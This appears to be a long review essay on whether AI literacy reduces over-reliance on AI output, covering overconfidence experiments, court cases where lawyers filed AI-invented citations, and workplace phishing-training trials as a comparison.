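Fernandes and colleagues compared participants in the first study with 3,543 people who had solved an average of 9.45 of the same problems without AI in earlier research. They describe the gain from ChatGPT as three points and the overestimate as four, but both are about 3.5. Their description makes it sound as if people's confidence grew by more than their performance.

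In the second study, using AI did not appear to cause the overestimate either, since people without AI overrated themselves by just as much. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by similar amounts.

People did overrate ChatGPT, though. In the first study, they thought it would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems on its own, but its real average was 13.65. This probably explains part of why they overestimated their own scores. People who expect a chatbot to be that accurate also have little reason to check its answers. The researchers classed 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in questions and accepting the answers without assessing them. Overrating your own ability can instead make you ignore good advice, as He and colleagues suspected when they designed their tutorial.

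### Self-rated knowledge and the size of the error

After the test, everyone who used ChatGPT filled in the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". They used its 31 items to rate their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. The table shows how the ratings of technical understanding correlated with other measures.

| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
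|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of own score | .21 | .20 |
| Actual score | −.06 | −.04 |
| Average confidence in each answer | .13 | .21 |
| Ability to tell own right answers from wrong ones | −.10 | −.21 |

People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more but did not solve more problems. The association with overestimation was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation. People one standard deviation above average in claimed technical understanding overestimated by less than one problem more than average. Overestimation was more weakly associated with critical appraisal (.10 and .14), and its association with practical use was not significant in either study.

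In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. That may be true, but a simpler explanation for the correlation is that people who rate themselves generously will report both a good understanding of AI and a high test score. The order of the questions could have contributed too, since people who thought the test had gone well may have rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported literacy is open to the same overestimation they were studying.

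Press coverage went further, with Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* presenting AI-literate users as the most overconfident. But the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns skill at the task, and in both studies the people who solved the fewest problems still overestimated their scores the most. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues use a statistical model to argue that this difference doesn't come from worse self-knowledge among weak performers. Part of the difference arises because someone who solved 16 of 20 problems can't overestimate by more than four.

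### How confidence can rise without better discrimination

People can have good metacognitive accuracy, meaning they estimate their total score well, without knowing which of their answers are wrong. A student who solves 13 of 20 problems and estimates that she solved 13 is perfectly accurate, even if she doesn't know which seven she missed. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones, and it is closer to what people need when they decide whether to accept an AI's output.

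Fernandes and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each answer. They measured sensitivity as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong answer of their own, so 50% means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity averaged 62% with ChatGPT in both studies and 61% without it. In the first study, people were on average 82% sure of their right answers and 77% sure of their wrong ones.

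Now suppose a course makes someone ten points more confident in every answer. The gap between her confidence in right and wrong answers is still five points, so her confidence is no better guide to which answers are wrong. But if she rechecks only answers she is less than 80% sure of, she will now recheck fewer answers, including fewer wrong ones. Her response bias has changed but her discrimination has not, as with a general warning, though in the opposite direction.

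Confidence rises in this way when its source is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Knowing how a language model predicts words makes people feel competent whatever the model has just written. Fluent and detailed explanations can have the same effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, found that people whose answers stayed closer to the AI's text ended up more confident in both themselves and the AI. Those who used the advice wrote more detailed answers but missed key information because they had not checked the output thoroughly.

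### Students, programmers and a flood barrier

Some recent studies measure reliance more directly, and their results on AI literacy conflict. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave 432 computing students at the University of Florida 14 short Python programs and asked what each would print. An AI assistant recommended an answer to each, with reasons, and six of its recommendations were misleading. Students accepted 98% of the good recommendations and 86% of the misleading ones. They decided correctly whether to accept a recommendation 62% of the time, compared with the 57% they would have reached by accepting every one.

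Self-rated AI literacy had almost no correlation with good decisions (r = .03), but the relationship between trust and reliance varied with literacy. Among students who reported low trust in the assistant, those with high literacy made about four percentage points more good decisions than those with low literacy, or roughly half a problem out of 14. Among students who reported high trust, there was practically no difference. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even people who know about AI may stop checking a system once they trust it.

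However, the students reported their trust after the task, and those who had noticed the misleading advice had good reason to trust the assistant less. The result could therefore mean that students who know more about AI lower their trust more when they catch an error. It could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested four student characteristics and the p-value for literacy (.014) is just short of significant after correcting for the number of tests.

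*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a study of programmers by Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, is more encouraging about AI literacy. It starts from the observation that a coding assistant can give bad advice because it lacks information. If a programmer has not shared a data file, the assistant may invent plausible column names. People tend to blame such failures on the adviser's ability and overlook the situation, which psychologists call correspondence bias. A programmer who knows how the assistant works should see why it failed, reject that suggestion and still accept good advice on the next task.

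According to OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, an AI vendor's summary of an experiment with 542 American programmers, those with higher AI literacy relied less on the assistant's advice, especially when it was flawed. A larger drop in reliance on bad advice than on good would suggest that they were better at telling the two apart, perhaps because the missing file gives a knowledgeable programmer a reason to doubt a particular suggestion. But programmers who know a lot about AI may also be better programmers, which alone would help them spot bad code.

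Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found the opposite relationship. They asked 407 people in the UK whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the chatbot's style. People who said they were more familiar with AI terms were more likely to reject it (standardised coefficient .18, p = .008), even though they rated the chatbot as less competent.

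Reported trust and behaviour again did not match. This isn't evidence of over-reliance, because the experts and the chatbot offered only opinions and there was no right answer. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and some people might have changed their minds just from being asked twice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who claimed to know about AI may have overrated their ability to judge its arguments, or followed them without thinking highly of the chatbot.

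### Less knowledge and more willingness to use AI

These studies all rely largely or wholly on self-reports, except possibly the one on programmers, whose method is unclear from the summary. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) instead used tests with right answers, and found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite.

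In one study, 234 American students took a 25-question test of AI knowledge and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. Among 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a different test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, lower scorers had a stronger preference for AI over a human on five tasks. The correlations in these three studies, calculated from the published test statistics, range from −.23 to −.32. In a fourth study, which used a general measure of interest in AI products with 1,000 people, the correlation was only −.07.

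Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. These people rated AI as less capable than others did and feared it more, but felt more awe. They were also keener on AI, though this relationship reversed when the tasks seemed to need only abilities that machines share with people, such as logic.

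If lessons make AI seem less magical, they might make people less eager to use it for writing poems or giving comfort. But willingness to use AI is different from willingness to accept its mistakes. A student who would never let a chatbot write her essay may still believe a wrong date it gives her. The studies measured what people wanted from AI or said they had done with it, but never gave them right and wrong outputs to judge.

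### Who learns about AI

The difference between tested and self-rated knowledge may explain some of the conflict. In most of Tully's studies, people with higher test scores were less willing to use AI, while in the flood study, people who rated their knowledge higher relied more on the chatbot. Self-ratings and test scores are almost unrelated in the studies that Verí pooled, so the people described as having high AI literacy could be quite different in each case. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* recommends that new questionnaires separate knowledge of AI from perceived competence and from what people do while using it.

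Even with better tests, a link between AI knowledge and reliance could reflect why people learned about AI. Some people read about it because they enjoy it and use it for everything, and others because they fear for their jobs. Knowledge will seem to increase reliance if most knowledgeable people are enthusiasts, and to reduce it if most are worried. A school couldn't use either pattern to predict what happens when it teaches a whole class, including pupils who would never have chosen the subject.

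Tully and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, including general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology and desire for autonomy, and found much the same relationship between AI knowledge and use. But they could adjust only for what they had measured. People also learn about AI by using it, so use can affect knowledge. In Tully's study, this should have raised frequent users' scores, so it can't explain why they scored lower. But in the aircraft study, people who were already comfortable taking advice from machines may have gained more experience with AI as a result.

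A correlation can be useful without revealing a cause. An employer deciding whose AI-assisted work to check would only need a measure that predicts who accepts wrong outputs. Self-rated literacy doesn't seem to predict this well. Among the Florida students, it was so weakly related to good decisions that checking the work of those who rated themselves lowest would have caught few more errors than checking the work of the same number of students chosen at random.

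## Lawyers who knew about fabricated citations and filed them

Most people in these studies risked little by accepting a wrong answer, but lawyers who submit one to a court can lose money, lose a client or be removed from the case. Courts have dealt with hundreds of lawyers who relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations of decisions that do not exist. Court records sometimes show what a lawyer knew about AI beforehand. Some lawyers had received warnings about invented citations, and at least one admitted knowing a rule that required him to check.

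Lawyers who file invented cases rarely do so because they are unable to check them. Any lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database, whereas many of the Estonian pupils couldn't solve the puzzles they were judging.

### From one case to more than two thousand

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a man sued an airline over an injury. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the man's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that using a reliable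 AI tool for help was not improper, but that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

One of the lawyers had searched for some of the cases and could not find them. According to the law firm Proskauer, he told the court he had falsely believed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". A four-minute text like the Estonian one might have corrected that belief. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, which he now calls naive.

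Charlotin's database held 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 712 that December (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer (39%) and 885 that involved people representing themselves. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

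Lawyers' share of the American cases has hardly changed. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, puts it at 208 of 524 in 2025 and 256 of 668 in the first seven months of 2026. The increase therefore comes from lawyers as well as from people without lawyers who turn to chatbots. A separate count by Law360 Canada also shows an increase, so the trend doesn't depend on one man's way of collecting cases. It found 111 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases between January 2024 and March 2026, only seven of them in 2024.

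Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, even if the court only issued a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

### Warnings before the filings

By 2025, American lawyers had access to a good deal of advice about fabricated citations. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI. As quoted by Vaquill, the opinion adds that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on" the tool and the task. This is sensible, but a lawyer can wrongly decide that a particular tool needs little checking.

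Some judges went further and required lawyers to confirm that they had checked their filings. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order to Show Cause re Sanctions* (2025) quotes a standing order that required anyone who used generative AI to draft a filing to disclose this and certify that they had verified the content. In that case, the lawyer filed a declaration revealing that AI had been used after the judge noticed possible errors in a brief and asked about it.

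Lawyers' own statements are better evidence of what they knew than advice issued to the whole profession, which a particular lawyer may not have read. In *Yi Sheng Fang et al. v. Hechalou US LLC*, a lawyer responsible for a filing with inaccurate case names and quotations said he was fairly new to generative AI but knew that errors could occur. Lawyers facing punishment have reasons to shape such self-reports, but claiming ignorance would usually seem safer, so an admission of knowledge is fairly believable.

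### A partner who knew his firm's rule

The evidence of what the lawyers knew is strongest in *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which an Alabama prisoner sued a former head of the state's prisons. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow defended the former official. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes how five false citations got into two of their motions in May 2025.

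Butler Snow had emailed all its lawyers in June 2023, the month of the *Mata* decision, to warn them that a language model's output could look perfectly researched yet be wholly inaccurate. The firm required them to get written permission before using the technology for research, and then to check the results fully with traditional methods. Matthew Reeves, a partner, told the court that he knew about the firm's limits on AI and had not complied with them.

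Reeves wanted cases to support two routine points about the exchange of evidence before a trial: that a lawyer can question a witness while other disputes about evidence remain open, and that boilerplate objections carry no weight. He asked ChatGPT for cases and added them to a colleague's drafts without looking any of them up. He called this "a serious error in judgment" but did not explain why he hadn't checked them.

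His earlier use of ChatGPT may have made it feel safe. He had asked it about diets, family trips and universities, and later about a witness's background, and he might never have discovered mistakes in those answers. He was probably also confident about the law, with good reason, since the firm later found real cases for both points. Someone who is sure of a conclusion and only needs a case to cite may not think the answer matters much.

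Judge Anna Manasco refused to treat the correct conclusions as a reason for leniency. She called them pure luck and argued that leniency would make unchecked AI more tempting to lawyers who already felt sure they were right. She publicly reprimanded Reeves and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. She considered fines inadequate, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She did not punish the firm, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct.

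The lawyer in Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* had even more reason to know better, because he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He cited real cases but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Catching this error required reading the decisions, not just checking that the cases existed.

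### A lawyer who misunderstood the tool

*Wadsworth v. Walmart* also involved a firm that had trained its staff, but its lawyer may not have learned what the training was meant to teach. In January 2025, lawyers for a family suing Walmart filed motions to keep certain evidence and wording out of the trial. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist, according to the *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025).

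Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at the firm Morgan & Morgan, had uploaded his draft to the firm's own AI tool and given it instructions such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine", the legal name for this kind of motion. He said he had never used AI in this way, and he did not verify the results.

The firm showed the court that it had trained employees not to use the tool this way. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Ayala's supervisor, Morgan (2025), dates the initial training to November 2024, when the firm introduced the tool to its lawyers, including Ayala. About two months later, Ayala relied on it for the motions. He told Morgan he had mistakenly thought it could fully research and draft briefs.

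If that is accurate, Ayala resembles the lawyer in *Mata* more than Reeves. He could have known that ChatGPT invents cases and assumed that a law firm's own tool would not. In Kirkpatrick's terms, his training would have failed at the level of learning rather than behaviour. That explanation also reflects better on him than carelessness would, although Judge Kelly Rankin found the lawyers honest and forthcoming.

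AI tools made for lawyers also invent things. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the rate at 17% to 33% for legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. Only 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name the tool, but Vaquill estimates that 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. In *Farris*, an April 2026 decision, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal database Westlaw. A course that teaches lawyers only to distrust ChatGPT could leave them unprepared for the tools their firms buy.

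### Colleagues who signed without checking

Six lawyers received sanctions in the Alabama and Wyoming cases, and four of them did not know that a colleague had used AI.

| Lawyer | Part in the filing | Check of the AI's citations | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alabama** | | | |
| Reeves | Added the citations from ChatGPT | None | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
| Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Looked only for grammar and typing errors | Same as Reeves |
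| Lunsford | Led the practice group and let his name appear on both motions | Skimmed one motion and did not review the other | Same as Reeves |
| **Wyoming** | | | |
| Ayala | Drafted the motions with the firm's AI tool | None | $3,000 fine, removal from the case |
| Morgan | Supervised Ayala and had his signature on the motions | Did not see the motions | $1,000 fine |
| Goody | Acted as local counsel and had her signature on the motions | Did not see the motions | $1,000 fine |

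A lesson about AI errors would have given those four lawyers no special reason to doubt the citations, because they thought a colleague had found the cases. They needed a habit of checking every citation, whatever its source.

In Alabama, each lawyer assumed someone else had checked. William Cranford said he did not normally check citations added by his supervisors. William Lunsford said the lawyer who added a citation was responsible for its accuracy. He and Reeves usually took citations from earlier briefs, where they knew the cases existed. This custom had developed over almost 15 years, and it seems to have worked until Reeves got citations from somewhere else and told nobody.

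In the Wyoming case, Morgan relied on the experience of Ayala, whom he supervised, and had seen no sign of trouble in Ayala's earlier work. Judge Rankin called this reliance understandable but held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty that comes with a signature. He also pointed out that the citations to the invented cases looked odd because they lacked references to specific pages and gave only a year where the usual format requires a full date. A careful reader could have noticed this without knowing anything about AI.

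Another reader would have helped with the Alabama motions too. Cranford had mistakenly put Lynette Potter's name on one of them. Potter, a Butler Snow lawyer who had published on the dangers of misusing AI in legal work, had never seen the motion. Judge Manasco released her without sanction, along with a junior lawyer who had only received copies of the drafts.

Courts differ on how to treat lawyers who trusted a colleague. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that two lawyers both violated their duties by presenting false citations without checking them, but fined only the one who drafted the document. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the court sanctioned a supervising lawyer, Lenden Webb, over a brief with a fake citation. It attributed the citation partly to AI and ultimately to a lack of care and supervision. In an earlier order in that case, *Hill v. Workday*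 (2025), the court found that the lawyers failed "to check or even try to read the cited law".

### The English High Court on guidance

Two senior English judges considered such filings in the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) and concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". They listed warnings that regulators and professional bodies had published since October 2023, including one from the Bar Council that told barristers not to take a language model's output on trust.

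Their judgment dealt with two cases. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim. She told the court that she knew AI "is not a reliable source" and denied using it for legal research, though she later said that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising it. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, but they did not decide which.

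The law centre that had hired her did not normally check citations from barristers. When the other side said it could not find the cases, the centre's solicitor approved the barrister's draft reply, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". He said he had thought the citations contained only minor mistakes.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a bank. Court staff examined 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI tools and had not verified it. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who received it. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not realised the cases were fake.

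Neither case clearly shows a lawyer who knew about AI's errors and accepted its output anyway, because the barrister denied using it and the solicitor trusted his client. Reeves, who admitted knowing his firm's rule, is better evidence for the judges' conclusion. But the judges were surely right that a warning achieves little in an office where nobody is responsible for checking. They called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so.

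### Courses as a penalty

Some courts have responded by ordering lawyers to learn about AI. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a 2024 Texas case that Judge Rankin summarises, the court fined a lawyer $2,000 and required a course on generative AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that another judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse" and imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course.

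If everyone already knows the risks of using AI, a course that explains them will not change much. Such a course suits a lawyer who believes that a chatbot cannot invent cases. The lawyer in *Fang* already knew that AI made errors, yet he was one of two lawyers who agreed to take courses on AI in legal writing. He might benefit more from practice checking a draft that contains some invented citations, as the French pupils practised questioning a chatbot's replies.

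The firms' remedies also differ in what people must remember. Morgan & Morgan added a box that lawyers must click at the start of each session to acknowledge the AI's limits and their own duties. The box resembles the reminder Bo and colleagues tested, and lawyers may soon click it without reading it. Butler Snow promised more training and a procedure for checking, before filing, that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The procedure would apply even when nobody suspects a colleague of using AI.

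Repeat offences could show whether being caught changes behaviour more than a warning does, but the timing is often unclear. A week after a judge heard about the five fake cases in *Ayinde*, another barrister told a different court that other documents drafted by the same trainee also cited non-existent cases. The trainee may have written them before anyone challenged the first set. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case over inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings. To conclude that an earlier warning had failed, we would need to know that the lawyer filed at least one of them after learning about the errors in another.

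### Why the cases give no rate

Reeves alone shows that awareness doesn't always prevent over-reliance. But even thousands of such cases couldn't show how often it does, because court decisions don't record the times a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it.

Suppose 1,000 lawyers use a chatbot for research, and 900 of them know that it invents cases. If 1% of those 900 file an invented citation and 10% of the other 100 do, then 9 of the offenders knew about the problem and 10 didn't. Almost half of the offenders knew, even though lawyers who knew were a tenth as likely to offend. As awareness spreads, nearly every lawyer in Charlotin's database will have known about the risk, no matter how much that knowledge helps.

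The growth of the database is just as hard to interpret. American entries involving lawyers increased almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, but the risk per filing would have stayed the same or fallen if the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI grew as much or more. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected many more cases had gone uncounted.

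The database also covers only over-reliance. It contains nothing about good research that cautious lawyers threw away.

A review after *Johnson v. Dunn* provides something closer to a rate. Butler Snow hired another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine federal court filings since April 2023 that involved any of the five lawyers named on the motions. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases. Butler Snow's warning may have worked for nearly two years before Reeves ignored it. But the five lawyers swore that they had never otherwise used a public chatbot to find citations for a court, so the warning may have had few invented cases to prevent.

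A similar audit of randomly chosen filings from many firms would be much more informative. If researchers also asked the lawyers, in confidence, whether they had used AI and who had checked the citations, they could estimate how often invented cases get through. They could also compare firms that only warn their lawyers with firms that require a check before every filing, although firms that require checks may be more careful in other ways.

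## Phishing training and what employees then click

Phishing emails pose as messages from a bank, a colleague or the IT department to get people to click a link or give away a password. For years, many employers have taught staff to recognise them, then sent harmless imitations and logged who clicked. These tests measure how often trained people accept something false, which court records can't show. The large workplace trials have mostly found small benefits from the lessons, but in one, the lessons made people click more.

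Phishing training, like financial education, has a longer research record than AI literacy instruction. The task is also similar, because employees have to notice a rare fake among genuine messages while their minds are on something else. They don't know which messages are tests. In Kirkpatrick's terms, click logs record behaviour on the job, often months after a lesson, whereas most experiments on AI lessons measure learning but not behaviour on the job.

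Phishing training is an imperfect comparison for AI literacy instruction. Unlike a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, phishing emails are designed to deceive, and the criminals who write them can adapt to what people have learned. But a phishing email often contains a clue that anyone can check, such as a link to the wrong website. A wrong answer about tax law may not, so phishing should be easier to teach. The logs also usually cover only the fake emails sent as tests, so an employee who stopped opening genuine messages would look like a success.

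### Ten simulated emails at a San Diego medical centre

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The medical centre randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. Each employee then received one of ten simulated phishing emails in each of eight months between January and October 2023.

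People in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page. Those in the other groups saw a short lesson instead, a method called embedded training. Some lessons were static pages of advice, and in others people had to answer questions. Each kind came in a generic version and a version about the email the person had just fallen for.

| Group | Average failure rate across the ten emails | Lessons completed |
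|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 13.8% | – |
| Static, generic | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Static, about the email | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Interactive, generic | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Interactive, about the email | 12.1% | 23.5% |

On average, the groups with lessons failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of about an eighth. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, the researchers estimated that the lessons reduced the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The benefit is therefore probably real but small.

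The benefit may have been larger for employees who saw a lesson. Only those who clicked got one, so most people in the training groups had not seen a lesson for much of the trial. The share of all employees who had failed at least once rose steadily from 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so on average about 30% had already failed when a later email arrived. If the whole benefit came from them, lessons lowered their failure rate by nearly 6 percentage points. An employer still gets only the smaller benefit averaged across all employees, because it can't tell in advance who will click.

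All staff also had to take a general security course every year, but how recently they had taken it made no significant difference to their odds of failing. The odds were 0.2% lower for every 30 days since the course (p = .06), whereas a fading benefit would have raised them. The comparison was not randomised. It also had no group that skipped the course, so it can't distinguish a permanent benefit from no benefit. A negligible benefit is the likelier explanation, since people tend to forget security training within months.

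### Why the interactive lessons look better than they may be

More than half of the visits to the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. They completed repeat lessons about as often as first ones, so boredom with the programme doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate.

Among people assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who had completed none. Among people assigned static lessons, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. These associations don't establish that employers should replace static lessons with interactive ones and require everyone to finish them.

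But neither comparison was randomised, because employees chose whether to finish their lessons. Conscientious people may both finish lessons and read emails carefully. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that self-selection should also have made people who finished a static lesson look better, which it did not. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the interactive lessons could have selected more careful people. Finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing a static one meant clicking a button at the bottom of a page.

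The researchers randomised the type of lesson, and the failure rates were almost the same, averaging 12.1% in the table for the static groups and 12.0% for the interactive ones. Low completion rates could hide a real advantage for interactive lessons, but the static groups did better than the control group, so there is little reason to think the static lessons did harm overall.

### Better results among volunteers

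Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University got much better results with PhishGuru, an early form of embedded training that used cartoons. *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft" Study* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) describes a trial with 515 students and staff. At the start, 52% of the control group and 48% of the training group clicked a simulated phishing link. Four weeks later, 44% of the control group clicked, compared with 24.5% of those assigned one or two lessons.

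Unlike most phishing studies, this one also included genuine emails. Clicks on those did not differ significantly between the groups, which is weak evidence that training helped people tell phishing from genuine emails rather than making them more cautious about both. The figures for genuine emails seem to cover only the 256 people who had clicked the first phishing link. In the last week, 39% of the untrained people among them clicked a genuine link, compared with about 34% of the trained people. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 7, so it is quite possible that training also reduced clicks on genuine links.

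In an earlier laboratory study by the same team, however, people who spent 15 minutes reading training material got better at spotting fake websites but also rejected more genuine ones. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses likewise rejected more of its correct answers.

The Carnegie Mellon participants had volunteered for the study, so they may have paid more attention to the lessons than hospital staff interrupted at work. Several faculty members, including two who worked on the study, also co-founded a company to sell PhishGuru. The result may still be right, but the later trials are a better guide to what an employer can expect, because they were much larger and their participants hadn't volunteered.

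### Lessons that made people feel safe

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested embedded training on 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Everyone received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a lesson page if they fell for one, for instance by submitting a password. This half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. They also submitted a password or enabled hidden code in an attachment 27% more often. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

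The lesson page may have reassured people. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so the percentages are rough. But in a later study, some employees told interviewers they took the lesson page as a sign that the IT department had stopped a real attack.

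The later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), tested which part of embedded training works. It sent 4,554 employees of a Swiss company three simulated phishing emails over six weeks and randomly assigned what would happen if they failed. Some got a lesson. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that they had failed and would have to take training if it happened again. The control group was not told about failures.

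| Response to a first failure | Gave details to two fake sites | Gave details to all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email about the failure | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Lesson and email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The table covers people who failed at least one test before the last email. The lesson helped, mainly by reducing the number who fell for everything, but the email that taught nothing about phishing did at least as well. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of embedded training comes from reminding people of the threat. The email also threatened people with compulsory training in front of their manager, so fear may explain part of its effect. Either way, people did not need new knowledge to improve, and even the most susceptible interviewees said the lesson had told them nothing new or useful.

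Neither compulsory training for people who failed twice nor a box of chocolates as a reward for reporting an email brought significant improvement. A lesson the next day worked about as well as an immediate one.

More recent evidence of harm is weaker. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences in various ways, the researchers estimate that a click and the lesson that follows it raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

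However, everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. Someone who clicks and suffers no harm may become less careful with or without a lesson. The repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails, but it was slightly worse after pages that marked the clues in the email. Each page was used in only one campaign, so differences between the emails may explain some of this. In San Diego, where lessons were assigned at random, those that marked the clues did about as well as generic ones.

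### A skill that fades, and that people may not use

People can learn to recognise phishing when they are looking for it. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a German public agency whose staff attended a three- to four-hour security tutorial. Volunteers sorted 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart, measured as d′, was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 just after it and 1.60 four months later. Response bias did not change significantly, so people seem to have learned the difference rather than simply become more suspicious.

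Six and eight months after the tutorial, staff no longer did significantly better on the test than before it. A smaller benefit could have remained undetected, because a different group of only 34 to 72 people took each test. But performance fell between the first two tests after the tutorial, which suggests that much of the improvement disappeared quickly.

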